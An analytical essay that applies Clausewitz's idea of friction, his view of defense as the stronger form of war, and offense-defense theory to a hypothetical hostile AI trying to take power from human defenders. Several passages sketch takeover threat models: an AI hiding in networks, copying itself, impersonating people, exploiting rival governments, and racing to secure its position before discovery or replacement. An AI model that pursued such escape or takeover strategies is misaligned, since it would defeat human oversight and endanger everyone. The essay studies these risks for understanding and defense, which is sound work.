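# Does friction weigh equally on an AI attacker and its human defenders?

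## What is friction in war, and how can two sides' friction be compared?

The Prussian officer and theorist Carl von Clausewitz used the word "friction" in *On War*, published after his death in 1831, for everything that makes action in war harder than it looks on paper, such as bad roads, late messages, tired people, wrong guesses and bad luck. Soldiers still use the word in this sense. It also comes up in arguments about whether an artificial intelligence could take power from humans against their will. Critics of takeover stories, including the strategy writer Adam Elkus, complain that only the humans in them meet friction. Others answer that the stories have this roughly right, because governments and armies are slow and divided, while a single-minded AI that adapts quickly would suffer less. Settling this disagreement requires comparing the two sides' friction, and it is not obvious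 how to do that.

Both camps assume a hostile AI, and the comparison doesn't depend on whether any AI system would in fact try to seize power. The AI attacker is the hostile system or a group of its copies. The human defenders are the governments, firms, armed forces and publics that would resist it with whatever tools they have, including their own AI.

### Clausewitz's account

In a short chapter on friction in Book I of *On War*, Clausewitz writes that "Everything is very simple in War, but the simplest thing is difficult." His first example is a traveler who expects to finish the last two stages of a day's journey by evening, four or five leagues with post-horses on the high road. The next-to-last station has no horses, or only bad ones. The traveler then meets hills, poor roads and a dark night, and is glad just to reach the next station and find a miserable bed. The journey was easy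 to understand, and no single setback would have ruined it, but the setbacks added up.

Friction also arises because an army is made up of individuals. In theory, a battalion's commander is responsible for carrying out the order, and discipline holds the men together so that the battalion runs smoothly. In practice, even the least important man can, by chance, cause delay or disorder. Danger and physical exertion make this much worse. Unlike friction in a machine, which is confined to a few points, friction in an army occurs everywhere, so chance events can disrupt it in a great many places. Clausewitz's example is the weather. Fog can hide the enemy until too late, stop a battery from firing at the right moment, or keep a report from reaching the general. Rain can turn a three-hour march into an eight-hour one and leave cavalry stuck in heavy ground when it should be charging.

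He also compares acting in war to walking in water. Walking is the simplest of movements, but even that is hard for someone immersed in a river. Nobody can remove friction of this sort, and it affects everything an army does, including the things it does well.

Clausewitz thought commanders could do something about friction. Experience teaches them which ideas will not work, and it teaches them not to expect a precision that friction rules out. A powerful will can also overcome friction, though it crushes the obstacles "but certainly the machine along with them". Anyone comparing two sides should therefore consider that a side that seems to be overcoming its friction may be wearing itself out.

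The word "friction" has two senses. The narrow sense, which is the original one, is resistance inside one's own forces. Watts (2004), in *Clausewitzian Friction and Future War*, traces the term to a letter that Clausewitz wrote to his future wife in September 1806, while in the field with a Prussian army that had three commanders-in-chief and two chiefs of staff. One chief of staff was his teacher, Gerhard von Scharnhorst, and Clausewitz complained that constant friction with the opinions of others was paralyzing this gifted man. Less than three weeks later, the French beat the Prussians at Jena and Auerstädt.

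Clausewitz developed the general concept from this over two decades. By 1811 he had added chance. In 1812 he sent the Prussian crown prince a list of eight sources of friction, including rumor, poor knowledge of the enemy, uncertainty about one's own strength, and the difficulty of supplying an army. In *On War*, general friction includes danger, physical exertion and uncertainty as well as the resistance inside the army, and it means whatever separates real war from war on paper.

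A side can have little friction in the narrow sense and still be exposed to uncertainty and chance. A lone saboteur has almost no friction in the narrow sense, because he has no subordinates to misread an order, but he may know next to nothing about the target and may run into a guard by accident. People who say that a unified AI would have an easier time than a quarrelling alliance are mostly talking about friction in the narrow sense. They may be right about that without having said much about uncertainty or chance.

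### Watts's three roots

Barry Watts is a retired US Air Force officer who flew over North Vietnam and later worked on the official survey of air power in the 1991 Gulf War. His study, written in 1996 and revised in 2004, rejects as wrong in principle a view then popular among American defense planners, that better sensors and computers would lift the "fog of war" and eliminate all or nearly all friction. To show why, Watts looked for the causes behind the long lists of frictions. He first identified eight sources in *On War*, adding to the familiar ones the physical and political limits on using force, the unpredictability of an enemy with a will of its own, and mismatches between ends and means. He then reduced the eight to three roots.

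One source of friction is human physical and cognitive limits. People can absorb, sort out and act on only so much information in a given time, and fear and exhaustion reduce that amount. Watts attributes these limits to evolution. He cites evidence that troops in continuous ground combat start to lose effectiveness sharply after about four days, and that this figure did not change between the American Civil War and 1991. Sleep, training and experience can hold off the problem, but Watts doubts that technology can remove it unless humans themselves change.

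Friction also arises because information is scattered across space and time. Watts borrows this argument from the economist Friedrich Hayek, who held that central planners could never run an economy as well as a market because no planner can gather the knowledge that the market uses. Some of that knowledge is spread across different places, and Watts allows that better networks may bring more of it together. Some of it does not exist yet. People often work out what they know or want only when they face a particular choice. An enemy who has planned a surprise attack can call it off at the last moment, and until then no spy can report the final decision. Other facts depend on later events. In February 1991 nobody could have known whether the American-led coalition had damaged Iraq's Republican Guard enough to stop it from threatening Kuwait again, because that depended on what Iraq did in 1994.

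People also have tacit knowledge, which covers things they can do but cannot spell out, such as recognizing a friend's face. Crews who fly together for years come to sense how the others will react in a crisis. The members of a squadron hold a great deal of such knowledge among them, and they recall most of it only when something prompts them. Watts suspects that much of it will never go into a database.

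The last root is nonlinearity. In a nonlinear process small differences at the start can produce large differences at the end, because each state of the system feeds into the next and the feedback can magnify the gap. Watts's best illustration is a toy model of land combat that James Dewar, James Gillogly and Mario Juncosa built at the RAND Corporation, an American research institute. Two armies, Blue and Red, wear each other down step by step. If B(n) and R(n) are their strengths at step n, then

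B(n+1) = B(n) − R(n)/2048

R(n+1) = R(n) − B(n)/512

so that one Blue soldier does as much damage as four Red ones. Each side sends for 300 more troops when the ratio of forces turns far enough against it, or when its own strength drops below 80 percent of the starting figure. The troops take 70 steps to arrive, and each side can call for them five times. If the ratio gets bad enough, or strength falls below 70 percent, the side withdraws and loses.

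When Blue starts with 830 troops, the model behaves as expected. The RAND researchers tried Red armies from 1,500 to 3,500, and Blue won every battle up to a Red strength of 2,696 and lost every battle above it. When Blue starts with 500, giving Red more troops can turn a Red victory into a defeat. Red wins when it starts with 884 troops and loses when it starts with 1,623, and the winner changes back and forth in between. The researchers ruled out rounding errors and similar artifacts and traced the behavior to the reinforcement decisions. When they scripted those decisions in advance, regardless of the state of the battle, the erratic results generally went away.

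The RAND team warned against assuming that mathematical chaos is necessarily related to the chaos of real battles. Watts goes further and treats the model as a strong hint about why combat is hard to predict. "Hint" seems the right word, since real commanders do not follow two-line rules. Still, both sides in the model act on exact figures, never disobey, and are never tired or frightened, yet a forecaster would have to run each case to learn who wins. Whatever nonlinearity contributes to friction does not seem to depend on human weakness.

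Watts's case for the permanence of friction relies heavily on human involvement. He says that the presence of humans "in the loop" seems enough by itself to make friction impossible to eliminate, and that all eight of his original sources of friction come down to things that affect how well human beings think and act. Taken literally, this would exempt an AI attacker from friction by definition, but whether an AI experiences friction is a question of fact. It makes more sense to ask whether the causes Watts describes would hamper any agent that has to act in an uncertain world against an opponent. Two of his three roots of friction, scattered information and nonlinearity, look as if they might hamper such an agent.

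Watts also expects technology to move friction around more than it removes it. He argues that reducing friction in one area will increase it sharply in other, unforeseen areas. Gardner (2024), in *Clausewitzian Friction and Twenty-First-Century War*, similarly concludes that newer sensors, networks, autonomous systems and computing appear to reduce some aspects of friction while amplifying others, and may introduce new ones.

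### Relative friction and how to gauge it

If friction never goes away, its presence alone cannot explain who wins. Watts argues that, from moment to moment in combat, the difference between the two sides' friction, or relative friction, matters more than the absolute level on either side. A side with severe friction can still win if its enemy has more. In 1991, as he puts it, the coalition's air forces were knee deep in friction while the Iraqis drowned in it. Trying to eliminate one's own friction is therefore the wrong goal, and even a small advantage in relative friction can matter a great deal because nonlinear feedback may enlarge it. Chance can also affect the two sides unequally. Clausewitz came to see accidents as opportunities for an alert commander, so a storm that ruins one side's plan may give the other an opening.

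Most of the usual arguments about AI cover friction on only one side, either the delays and surprises an AI attacker would face or the confusion among its human defenders. Neither is enough to show whether the attacker would win or lose, because friction's effect on the outcome depends on the difference between the two sides.

The thesis needs one qualification, which comes from Watts's own historical examples. Germany in 1940 and the coalition in 1991 each had far less friction than the enemy, but their own friction still kept them from fully achieving an important aim. Relative friction may decide which side comes out ahead, while a side's own friction limits how much it achieves. That limit could matter a good deal to an attacker whose plan fails unless nearly all of it succeeds.

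Watts proposes two rough measures of relative friction. The first is decision-cycle time, which is how long a side takes to notice a change, interpret it, decide and act. He compares a large gap in cycle times to a chess game in which one player makes two moves for each of the other's. The second is the set of viable options each side still has. As a campaign goes badly, the loser's set shrinks, until its best remaining option may be to save what troops and equipment it can.

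Counting a side's options shows whether it can still do anything useful, which measuring its speed or knowledge does not. A pilot who sees a missile a second before it strikes understands the situation perfectly but has no useful response left. Option count and cycle time can also favor different sides. If an AI attacker decides in seconds but has only one workable move, while the human defenders need a week to decide but have a dozen, the attacker is ahead on cycle time and the defenders on options. Watts gives no way to weigh one measure against the other.

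Watts acknowledges that his two measures, cycle times and options, are rough. He drew them from two similar campaigns and does not claim that they apply everywhere. He can imagine measuring cycle times in hours or days, at least for particular stages of a past war, but options are harder to quantify. The historian Alan Beyerchen, whose questions led Watts to look for measures, suggested that the balance between two sides resembles a shape that keeps changing in a space of many dimensions, which no single number can capture. The measures also don't show whether a side's means suit its ends. An army may act quickly and have many options in a war that cannot give its government what it wants. Watts knows of no common scale for things as different as danger, chance and political restraint. He thinks that people who want one may be longing for "simple, quantitative metrics where none are possible".

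He adds that numbers work best for small tactical encounters, such as fights between a few aircraft. In his experience, political aims so pervade strategy that judgments at that level stay qualitative. A struggle over who holds power is far from a small tactical encounter, and there is no past campaign by an AI attacker to study. We may be able to say with some confidence that a given kind of friction would weigh more on one side, but adding the kinds up into a total would be harder.

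A more modest approach sorts friction by where it arises and compares the sides under each heading. *The "Finely-Honed Blade"* (Samuels, 2020) uses a scheme of this kind from the management researcher Stephen Bungay. The knowledge gap is the difference between what commanders would like to know and what they do know. The alignment gap is the difference between what they want their units to do and what the units actually do (this military term is unrelated to the "alignment" of AI systems). The effects gap is the difference between what an action should achieve and what it does achieve, even when everyone has followed orders.

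Samuels shows that armies try to close different gaps depending on how they picture war. An army that thinks war is broadly predictable writes detailed orders and insists on obedience, which narrows the alignment gap. An army that expects chaos lets junior officers act on what they see, and worries less about whether they do exactly what headquarters intended. The scheme doesn't produce a friction score, but it makes it harder to mistake unity for knowledge, because even perfect obedience closes only the alignment gap.

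### Can one side add to the other's friction?

Relative friction can shift in a side's favor when its own friction falls or the enemy's rises. John Boyd, an American fighter pilot and military theorist, thought that Clausewitz had considered only the first. In margin notes in his copy of *On War*, quoted in *Reconsidering Clausewitz on Friction* (Garard, 2023), Boyd agreed that commanders should overcome friction but asked, "why not magnify friction for the adversary commanders?"

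Boyd pressed the point in a 1989 lecture to Marine Corps officers, which Marine officer Ian T. Brown describes in The Strategy Bridge's *John Boyd on Clausewitz*. Clausewitz had recommended method and routine to reduce an army's own friction. Boyd objected that routine also reduces the enemy's friction, because it makes the army predictable and so easier to fight. He had a similar complaint about the advice to move with the utmost speed, because the enemy may be doing the same and may be faster. A commander should aim to be faster than the enemy.

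Watts largely sides with Boyd. He grants that a few passages in *On War* hint at using friction against the enemy, but he agrees that Clausewitz never developed the idea. Samuels takes up the idea in *Friction, Chaos and Order(s)*, assessing styles of command both by how well they reduce an army's own friction and by how they increase the enemy's.

Boyd's remark about routine also complicates the subtraction, because it implies that a single choice can lower both sides' friction. A standard procedure is then worth having only if it helps the side that adopts it more than it helps an opponent who has learned to expect it. That opponent could be an AI that has studied the other side's manuals, or human defenders who have spent years observing how a model behaves.

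Garard, a former Marine officer, thinks that Boyd misunderstood friction. She sees it as a condition and not an object. It describes how a side's plans and intentions relate to what it manages to do, so no one can "unleash" it. She also imagines a reply from Clausewitz, in which he argues that commanders are uncertain about most of what they need to know, even the state of their own forces, and so cannot be sure enough of the enemy to affect it in the way they intend. He would have them keep their own side simple instead, because that is hard enough.

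Garard's correction seems sound, but it weakens Boyd's argument less than it first appears to. She accepts that one side can create more dangerous and uncertain situations that induce more friction, for example by forging an order or cutting a supply line, and that is most of what Boyd was asking for. Her remaining objection is that whoever creates such a situation cannot control whom it harms, so it may harm both sides or backfire. Garard restates Boyd's aim as making the adversary's picture of the world as inaccurate as possible without the adversary noticing and rebuilding it. This takes a good understanding of how the adversary thinks.

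Whether friction weighs equally on an AI attacker and its human defenders therefore depends on three things. The first is which of Watts's sources of friction an AI shares. It does not share human tiredness and fear, though it may have limits of its own, and neither side is obviously exempt from scattered information and nonlinearity. The second is which sources weigh more on institutions than on a single agent. In a letter of 1806, Clausewitz was already complaining about an institution with too many commanders and too much respect for habit. The third is which side is better placed to add to the other's friction, which depends partly on speed and access and partly on which side has the better model of its opponent.

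## Why did Clausewitz call defense the stronger form of war, and does his reasoning hold against an AI?

The same delays and accidents can hurt one side more than the other if that side needs more things to go right. Clausewitz thought the attacker usually did, which is partly why he called defense the stronger form of war. If his reasons also apply to an AI attacker, human defenders have an advantage that doesn't depend on speed or good organization.

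### What the claim says

Clausewitz, in *Offence and Defence*, the chapter that opens Book VI of *On War*, defines defense as waiting for a blow and warding it off. Defenders still hit back, and he describes defense as "a shield formed of blows delivered with skill". The defender has the negative aim of preserving something, while the attacker has the positive aim of conquering it. Preserving is easier than acquiring, so if both sides have equal means, defending is easier than attacking. But a successful attack adds to a side's means, which a successful defense does not. Clausewitz therefore recommends defense only to a side that is too weak to attack, and expects it to switch to attacking once it feels strong enough.

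Attackers might win most of the wars they start even if Clausewitz is right, because they choose when to attack, and a sensible attacker waits until its advantage is large enough to make up for using the weaker form. Clausewitz had watched Napoleon win as an attacker for years, and an article in Military Strategy Magazine describes him trying to reconcile the strength of defense with the success of Napoleon's aggressive methods. Smith (2023), in *Co-Opting Clausewitz*, adds that the claim is abstract and has to assume no great disparity between the sides in factors such as numbers, morale and supply. Smith applies the claim to Ukraine and warns against treating any war's result as proof of it. Russia might have taken Kyiv in 2022 if it had planned better and faced a less popular president than Zelensky.

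Clausewitz's claim is therefore little comfort against an AI far more capable than everyone opposing it. It implies only that the AI needs a larger advantage to take power than to hold it. An AI that judged its chances well would wait until it had that advantage, so human defenders shouldn't expect an even fight.

Clausewitz gives two general arguments that defense is the stronger form. First, he says that if attack were stronger, nobody would ever defend, because attack also has the more rewarding aim. This doesn't quite follow, since a country that wants nothing from its neighbors would still defend itself if they invaded. Second, he observes that generals fighting in two places attack with their stronger army and defend with their weaker one, and that nobody has heard of the reverse. This is better evidence, but it only shows what generals believed. His case depends mostly on his more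 specific reasons.

### Time and possession

Clausewitz says that all unused time counts in the defender's favor. Whenever the attacker stops, whether from misjudgment, fear or laziness, the defender keeps what he had and "reaps where he has not sowed". Clausewitz thought this had saved Prussia from ruin more than once in the Seven Years' War. He compares the defender to the party in possession in a lawsuit, who has the easier time.

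This is the reason most closely connected to friction. Friction mostly prevents or delays action. Suppose that bad roads and misread orders delay each army by a week. The attacker loses a week of conquest, but the defender loses much less because he still holds the land. Clausewitz doesn't say so himself, but it seems to follow that equal friction would favor the defender.

Humans currently hold what an AI attacker would want to take, including governments, armies, power stations and data centers, and they keep it if the attacker's plan stalls. But delay helps them only if it doesn't make their position worse. An army camped at the border uses up its supplies, and the defenders can see it. An AI hidden inside other people's networks might spend the time gaining access and money while the defenders don't know there is a threat. Delay would then help whichever side was improving its position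 faster. That could still be the human side, because researchers might get better at detecting hostile systems, or the developer might retire the model for ordinary commercial reasons, so an AI that expected to be replaced would have limited time to act.

The two sides can also swap aims. Once an AI has copied itself onto many computers, the humans have to remove it, while it only has to stay, which is the easier task. *How to kill a rogue AI*, in Vox, notes that today's models already run across several data centers and that shutting down a rogue one might mean shutting down large parts of the internet. In *Evaluating Select Global Technical Options for Countering a Rogue AI*, written for RAND, Vermeer (2025) examined three drastic options: a nuclear explosion in space whose electromagnetic pulse would disable electronics, a global internet shutdown, and specialized AI tools that would hunt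 the rogue system. According to Deep News' summary of the paper, *No "Ultimate Weapon" Against AI?* (2025), none of the three is reliable and all risk catastrophic damage.

This is a serious problem for the hope that possession will protect humans, but not a decisive one. An AI that merely survives on scattered machines has taken little more than some computing power. To take power from humans, it has to return to the positive aim of conquest, and delays then work against it again.

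### Surprise and attack from several sides

In *The Relations of the Offensive and Defensive to Each Other in Tactics*, Clausewitz names surprise, ground, and attack from several sides as the three things that decide a battle, leaving aside numbers and the quality of the troops. The attacker can achieve one complete surprise by striking the whole enemy force with the whole of his own. The defender can surprise him throughout the fight, because the attacker has to approach on visible roads while the defender stays hidden until almost the decisive moment. The attacker can more easily surround the whole defending army, but once the battle has begun, the defender can more easily strike parts of the attacking force from several directions.

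Surprise matters more on the scale of a whole war. In *The Relations of the Offensive and Defensive to Each Other in Strategy*, Clausewitz says that it often ends a war at one stroke. But he doesn't think it shifts the balance much toward the attacker, because it requires a great and uncommon error by the other side. Smith notes that Clausewitz thought preparations for war were so extensive that newspapers would usually announce the war before anyone fired a shot.

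Surprise depends on the victim having poor information, so this is a claim about friction, and probably the one that applies least well to an AI attacker. An AI has no regiments to assemble, and it could look for flaws in software, collect passwords and copy itself without doing anything newspapers would report. It might therefore need only ordinary inattention from the defender, rather than the extraordinary mistake that Clausewitz's attacker needs.

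Taking power, however, is a much larger job than breaking into computers. At some point people have to start obeying the AI, or machines it controls have to be able to coerce them, and it is harder to prepare for that in secret. An incomplete surprise would also leave many defenders who know they are under attack. It is less clear whether they could surprise the attacker in turn. Clausewitz's defender is hidden, but an attacker that can read the defenders' computers would see any plans they made by email. They could keep their plans secret by meeting in person and sending messages by hand, but this would slow them down.

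RAND's *Infinite Potential* exercise gives some idea of the confusion. Participants played the senior officials who advise the US president on national security during a global cyberattack. About a week into the game, RAND told them that uncontrolled AI agents were responsible and that nobody knew the agents' motives. Identifying the attacker emerged as a key need because international responses depended on it. The designers had scripted the week of ignorance, so the exercise is evidence about how officials might cope with not knowing their enemy, but not about whether an AI could stay hidden for that long.

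Clausewitz's argument about attacks from several sides depends more on geography than on friction. He says that in a whole theater of war, armies are too far apart to catch an enemy in crossfire, and a defender in the middle can move troops along shorter routes. Distance matters little on a computer network, so an AI attacker whose copies could coordinate might hit a port, a hospital and a ministry in the same minute. The defenders can send a software fix just as quickly, but repair crews still have to drive to each site.

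In the chapters on attack in the Project Gutenberg edition of *On War*, he also concedes that the attacker has two advantages in wars where neither side seeks a decisive outcome. The attacker can judge the defender's intentions more easily than the defender can judge his, and the defender has to commit himself first, which gives the attacker "the advantage of playing the last hand". An AI would find it at least as easy to judge the intentions of human defenders who publish their laws, security standards and emergency procedures.

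### Fortresses, people and allies

An invading army leaves its own fortresses and depots behind, while the defender stays close to his. If one of the defender's fortresses lies near the invader's line of communication, the invader must leave a force at least twice the size of its garrison to watch it. Clausewitz adds in *Excerpts from On War* that a fortress that withstands a full siege is worth more than one so strong that the enemy leaves it alone, because the stronger one ties down no enemy troops.

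The nearest equivalent for human defenders is a computer system that they have hardened or cut off from outside networks. *Hardening against AI takeover is difficult but we should try*, a forum post, discusses a RAND paper that is optimistic about protecting critical infrastructure from a superintelligence, an AI far more capable than any human, though the post's title is more cautious. Clausewitz's remark about impregnable fortresses suggests also asking whether an AI attacker can ignore the system. If it can, a sealed network protects only what is inside it. A power company's control room is more valuable if its staff can cut the electricity to a data center that the AI has seized, because the AI then has to deal with them.

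Clausewitz explicitly links the population to friction. When a country calls out its last reserves or arms its people, he writes, "all friction is diminished" for the defender. Even without an uprising, everything works more smoothly at home. The inhabitants do nothing for the invader unless he forces them, and forcing them uses up his troops. They also give the defender information, mostly in small pieces, because every patrol and sentry asks the locals for news. The population therefore lowers the defender's friction while raising the invader's.

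Clausewitz expects the public to help the defender only if it is not "wholly disaffected", and he allows that some inhabitants may prefer the invader to their own army. An AI attacker might also find local help, even though nearly everyone would have a stake in stopping it. A government or faction might want its help against a rival, and it might hire people who had no idea who was employing them. It may also be harder to recognize than a human invader. A Russian villager in 1812 could recognize a French soldier, but a clerk who answers the phone may not be able to tell that the caller is a copy of a hostile AI. If the attacker can impersonate locals, the small pieces of news that defenders get from the population could mislead them.

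An AI attacker still has a burden if it needs people to sign for deliveries, repair machines and guard buildings. It has to keep deceiving, paying or frightening many of them for as long as it needs them, and any of them might talk. An AI that needed few helpers, for a short time, would avoid most of this burden.

Clausewitz lists allies last among the defender's resources. He argues that other states usually have an interest in keeping the existing order, so a state under attack will find more friends than enemies. He then has to explain why nobody came to Poland's aid when three neighbors divided it among themselves. He answers, harshly, that Poland could no longer defend itself and that a state cannot rely entirely on others to keep it alive. He also had a low opinion of how well allies cooperate, from which Smith concludes that an attacker can exploit their divisions. An AI attacker could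 easily divide rival governments that each hoped to control it or suspected each other of having launched it.

A defender's popular and foreign support depends on politics, and a recent criticism of the whole theory is based on this. *Righteous Resistance* (2025), an article in *War in History*, concludes that Clausewitz never proves that defense is inherently stronger, and that his own arguments tend to show that its merits depend largely on the defender's political circumstances. The criticism looks correct about popular support and allies, so human defenders can't count on either merely because they are defending. It seems less damaging to Clausewitz's argument that unused time favors the defender, since time should help any defender whom the delay doesn't weaken.

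### Does an AI attacker weaken as it advances?

Clausewitz thought an attacking army grows weaker as it advances. His best evidence is Napoleon's invasion of Russia. The central army that Napoleon led toward Moscow had 301,000 men when it crossed the river Niemen on June 24, 1812. By mid-August, after 52 days and about 350 miles, it had lost 105,500 of them, not counting a detachment left elsewhere. Clausewitz attributes at most 10,000 of these losses to battle, so about 95,000 men had fallen sick or dropped out on the march. By the time the army reached Moscow, it had lost 198,000 men in total.

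Clausewitz gives several causes for this kind of decline. The attacker has to garrison what he takes, guard the roads behind him and besiege fortresses. He moves away from his supplies and reinforcements while the defender falls back on his own. Clausewitz compares a conquering army to a lamp whose oil sinks further from the flame. Misunderstandings also take longer to discover and correct. The danger rouses the defender to greater efforts and may bring in other powers, while the winning side tends to relax.

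Of these causes, sickness, straggling, late reinforcements and misunderstandings are clearly friction. Garrisons are not, because a good planner can foresee the need for them, and neither is the defender's greater effort, because it is the work of an opponent. Defenders also suffer the friction of the march when they march. The Russians who chased Napoleon out set off with 120,000 men and reached Vilna with 30,000, and few of the missing had died in battle.

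An AI attacker that runs on its enemies' own computers has no marching troops, stragglers or supply wagons, and it can reinforce itself as fast as it can copy itself. Clausewitz does list ways in which an invader gains strength as he advances, such as taking over provinces and living at the enemy's expense, but he says that these gains work slowly and indirectly. A captured data center could run more copies of the AI the same day, so advancing might bring the attacker closer to its supplies.

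That is the best case for an attacker that never tires, and it depends on counting only computing power. The AI's supply line is short, but its enemies control it from the start. Its machines need electricity, cooling, spare parts and eventually new chips, all of which people provide. Napoleon could send to France for more men, but an AI attacker has no home country, so a violent takeover that wrecked the economy would also wreck whatever kept the AI running. It would have to persuade or force people to keep working through the conquest, or else hide the conquest from them. It would also have to hold what it took, and although its copies could easily watch over a captured network, they couldn't stand guard at a power station.

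An AI attacker currently depends completely on humans, who build, power and repair every large data center. A far more capable AI might control enough robots and factories to do without them, and the argument would then lose most of its force. Until then, an AI attacker avoids the losses an army suffers on the march, but it still has to hold what it takes and still provokes resistance. It also depends on its enemies for supplies more than any invading army would accept.

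### The culminating point

If an attacker keeps losing strength, there must be a point at which he should stop. Clausewitz, in *Culminating Point of the Attack*, says that a few attacks lead straight to peace, but most lead only to a point where the attacker has just enough strength left to defend what he holds and wait for peace. If he goes further, the advantage shifts to the defender, whose reaction is usually much more violent than the original attack.

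Clausewitz himself points out a puzzle here. If defense is the stronger form, an attacker who can still advance should be perfectly safe when he stops and defends. Clausewitz answers that defense has four advantages: ground, a prepared theater of war, popular support, and the benefit of waiting. An attacker who halts deep in enemy country keeps only the advantage of ground in full. He has prepared nothing there, the people are against him, and waiting helps him less because an occupation stirs the other side to act.

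Friction also makes the culminating point hard to recognize. A commander has to guess whether the enemy army will shatter or fight harder after the first blow, and whether other powers will be frightened or join in. An attacker with momentum may also find it easier to go on than to stop, like a horse pulling a load uphill. Clausewitz thought most generals stop too early for fear of overshooting, and that bold ones often go too far.

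If an AI attacker has a culminating point, it might reach it by running out of secrecy. A hidden attacker benefits because nobody is looking for it, but each large step makes discovery more likely, and once discovered, it cannot easily hide again. Before humans found out what was happening, it would therefore need to reach a position from which they could not dislodge it. It would also have to guess where that position lay, with no earlier campaigns to go by.

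The contrary view is that an AI attacker would have no culminating point, because each gain would make the next one easier. Clausewitz allows that an attacker's superiority may grow during the attack, though it usually shrinks, and that the enemy may fall before the attacker's strength runs out. Which view is right depends on whether the AI would gain strength from what it captured faster than humans could find it and respond. There are no data on that, and the answer could differ between an AI that needs months of human labor and one that needs a few days.

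Human defenders could also pass a culminating point, because removing an AI from the world's computers is itself an attack. They would have advanced too far if the public gave up before the last copies were gone. *How to kill a rogue AI* compares the damage from such an effort to the Russians letting Moscow burn to defeat Napoleon. The comparison is apt, except that the Russians could lose a city and still draw on the rest of an enormous country. A modern state that shuts down its networks also shuts down payments, hospitals and its own communications, and it has no second internet to fall back on.

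### Changing methods and lasting ground

Clausewitz knew that attackers had sometimes had the upper hand. His short history of tactics begins with the Thirty Years' War and the War of the Spanish Succession, when drawing up an army for battle was a major operation and defenders had the advantage because they had already done it. Attackers gained the advantage when troops learned to maneuver better. Defenders won it back by taking positions behind rivers and valleys or on high ground. Attackers then became mobile enough to cross broken country in separate columns and go around these positions. When defenders stretched their lines to prevent this, attackers massed at a few points and broke through. In the most recent wars of his time, defenders had responded by keeping their troops concentrated and, where possible, hidden until the attacker showed his plan.

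Clausewitz concluded that contempt for defense had always come from a particular method of defense becoming outdated. If attackers found a powerful new means of attack, defenders would have to change their methods again. He thought such a discovery "not very probable", because war had become so simple and natural. He was wrong about that, since tanks and bombers arrived within a century of his death, though defenders adapted to both.

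His history gives some reason to expect that humans would adapt to AI attackers too. But the changes he describes took nearly two centuries, and armies that lost a battle usually got to fight another. If a single defeat by an AI were permanent, the defenders might never get to use what they learned from it. Failed attacks by weaker systems could give defenders practice, if those systems behaved enough like the stronger ones.

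Clausewitz thought that defenders could always rely on ground, however the methods of war changed. By ground he meant obstacles such as hills and marshes, cover that hides troops, and the advantage of knowing even unremarkable country. An obstacle on the attacker's map is already part of his plan, so it isn't friction in itself. Cover and local knowledge do create friction, because they leave the attacker with worse information than the defender.

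If the ground is the computer network, humans probably don't know it better than an AI attacker would. The AI could have read the manuals and much of the software, and could explore the network faster than any administrator. It would also already be inside, so the defenders could not watch for its approach. But they can change the network quickly, as no army can change a hill, by disconnecting machines, replacing passwords and reinstalling software. These changes make the attacker's map out of date, though they also disrupt the defenders' own work.

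The better candidate for lasting ground is the physical world that the network depends on: buildings, cables, switches, generators, and the people who look after them. Technicians have tacit knowledge of their sites and can unplug a machine by hand, while an AI attacker has to work through robots or people. Unlike Clausewitz's hills, though, this ground can come to favor the attacker before any fighting starts. As firms automate their power plants, warehouses and repair work, fewer people are on site and software controls more of the equipment. An AI attacker that took over that software would hold much of the ground the defenders were relying on.

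## What does offense-defense theory say, and where does friction enter it?

Clausewitz argued that an attacker needs greater means than a defender, but he never said how much greater. Political scientists have been trying to work that out since the 1970s. Their measure, the offense-defense balance, is how much an attacker must invest, relative to the defender, to have a given chance of success. If a state has to spend $3 million on its forces to defeat a neighbor that has spent $1 million, the balance is 3:1. A new weapon that lowers the ratio to 2:1 shifts the balance toward offense.

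A prediction that AI will help attackers more than defenders, or the reverse, is a claim about the offense-defense balance. Friction affects this balance because a side that wastes half its effort has to invest twice as much for the same result. But theorists have mostly defined the balance for two sides that use their forces well, so the theory has to account for friction before it can help with an AI attacker and its human defenders.

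### How the definition developed

Jervis (1978), in *Cooperation Under the Security Dilemma*, used the offense-defense balance to explain why states that want only safety can still threaten each other. The security dilemma is that the steps a state takes to protect itself often make its neighbors less safe. The dilemma is milder when defense has the advantage, because a state can then protect itself without gaining much power to invade others.

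Garfinkel and Dafoe (2019) point out in *How does the offense-defense balance scale?* that Jervis described the ease of attack in two ways: how far money spent on attack goes compared with money spent on defense (the investment ratio), and how much a side gains by moving first. Later writers mostly kept the investment ratio and treated first-strike advantage separately. This makes the concept cleaner, but moving first might be a hidden AI's greatest advantage, and an investment ratio would not show it.

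Van Evera (1998), in *Offense, Defense, and the Causes of War*, proposes measuring the offense-defense balance by either the chance that a determined aggressor could conquer a state with comparable resources, or the resource advantage the aggressor would need for a given chance of conquest. He agrees with Clausewitz that conquering is almost never easier than defending, so he uses "offense dominant" to mean only that conquest is easier than usual. He argues that the balance depends on geography, social structure and alliances as well as military technology and doctrine.

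He gives an example that shows when friction would matter most. Suppose the ratio of forces between two states flips from 2:1 to 1:2. If attackers need a 3:1 advantage to conquer, neither state can conquer the other before or after the shift. If they need only 1.5:1, the first state could conquer the second before the shift, and the second could conquer the first after it. If two sides instead start out equal, and late orders and breakdowns reduce the defender's strength by a third, the attacker gains a 1.5:1 advantage. That is enough to conquer if attackers need 1.5:1 but not if they need 3:1, so the same amount of friction does more harm when defense starts with a smaller advantage.

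Glaser and Kaufmann (1998), in *What Is the Offense-Defense Balance and How Can We Measure It?*, define the balance as the cost of the forces an attacker needs to take territory divided by the cost of the forces the defender has deployed.

### Is the concept too vague to use?

Jack Levy objected in 1984 that writers on the offense-defense balance meant so many different things by it that the concept was too vague to be useful in analysis. Later definitions did not end the complaint. Lynn-Jones (2001), in *Does Offense-Defense Theory Have a Future?*, reports that critics thought Van Evera had included too many factors for the balance to be measured. They also thought his main prediction came close to being true by definition. If the balance means how feasible conquest is, and includes everything that affects conquest, then the prediction that wars are likelier when conquest is easy adds little.

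James Davis, Bernard Finel and Stacie Goddard challenged both 1998 articles in letters that the journal printed as *Taking Offense at Offense Defense Theory*. According to Lynn-Jones, critics said that Glaser and Kaufmann's ratio left out how the two sides' actions interact in war, and that it still did not separate the balance from power and skill. Other scholars tested versions of the balance and concluded that they could not explain the outcomes of battles or the frequency of wars.

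Lynn-Jones defends the theory but gives up on finding a single balance. He wants scholars to accept that there are several theories, with different balances for a pair of states, a region or the whole world. Garfinkel and Dafoe similarly define a balance only for a particular objective, form of conflict and set of actors.

This seems the right response to Levy, and it implies that "AI favors offense" is too vague to test. It's more useful to ask what an attacker must spend to break into a hospital's computers, or to keep control of a power station for a month. One of these tasks could favor the attacker and the other the defender. An AI attacker that tried to take power would need to succeed at many such tasks, each with its own balance.

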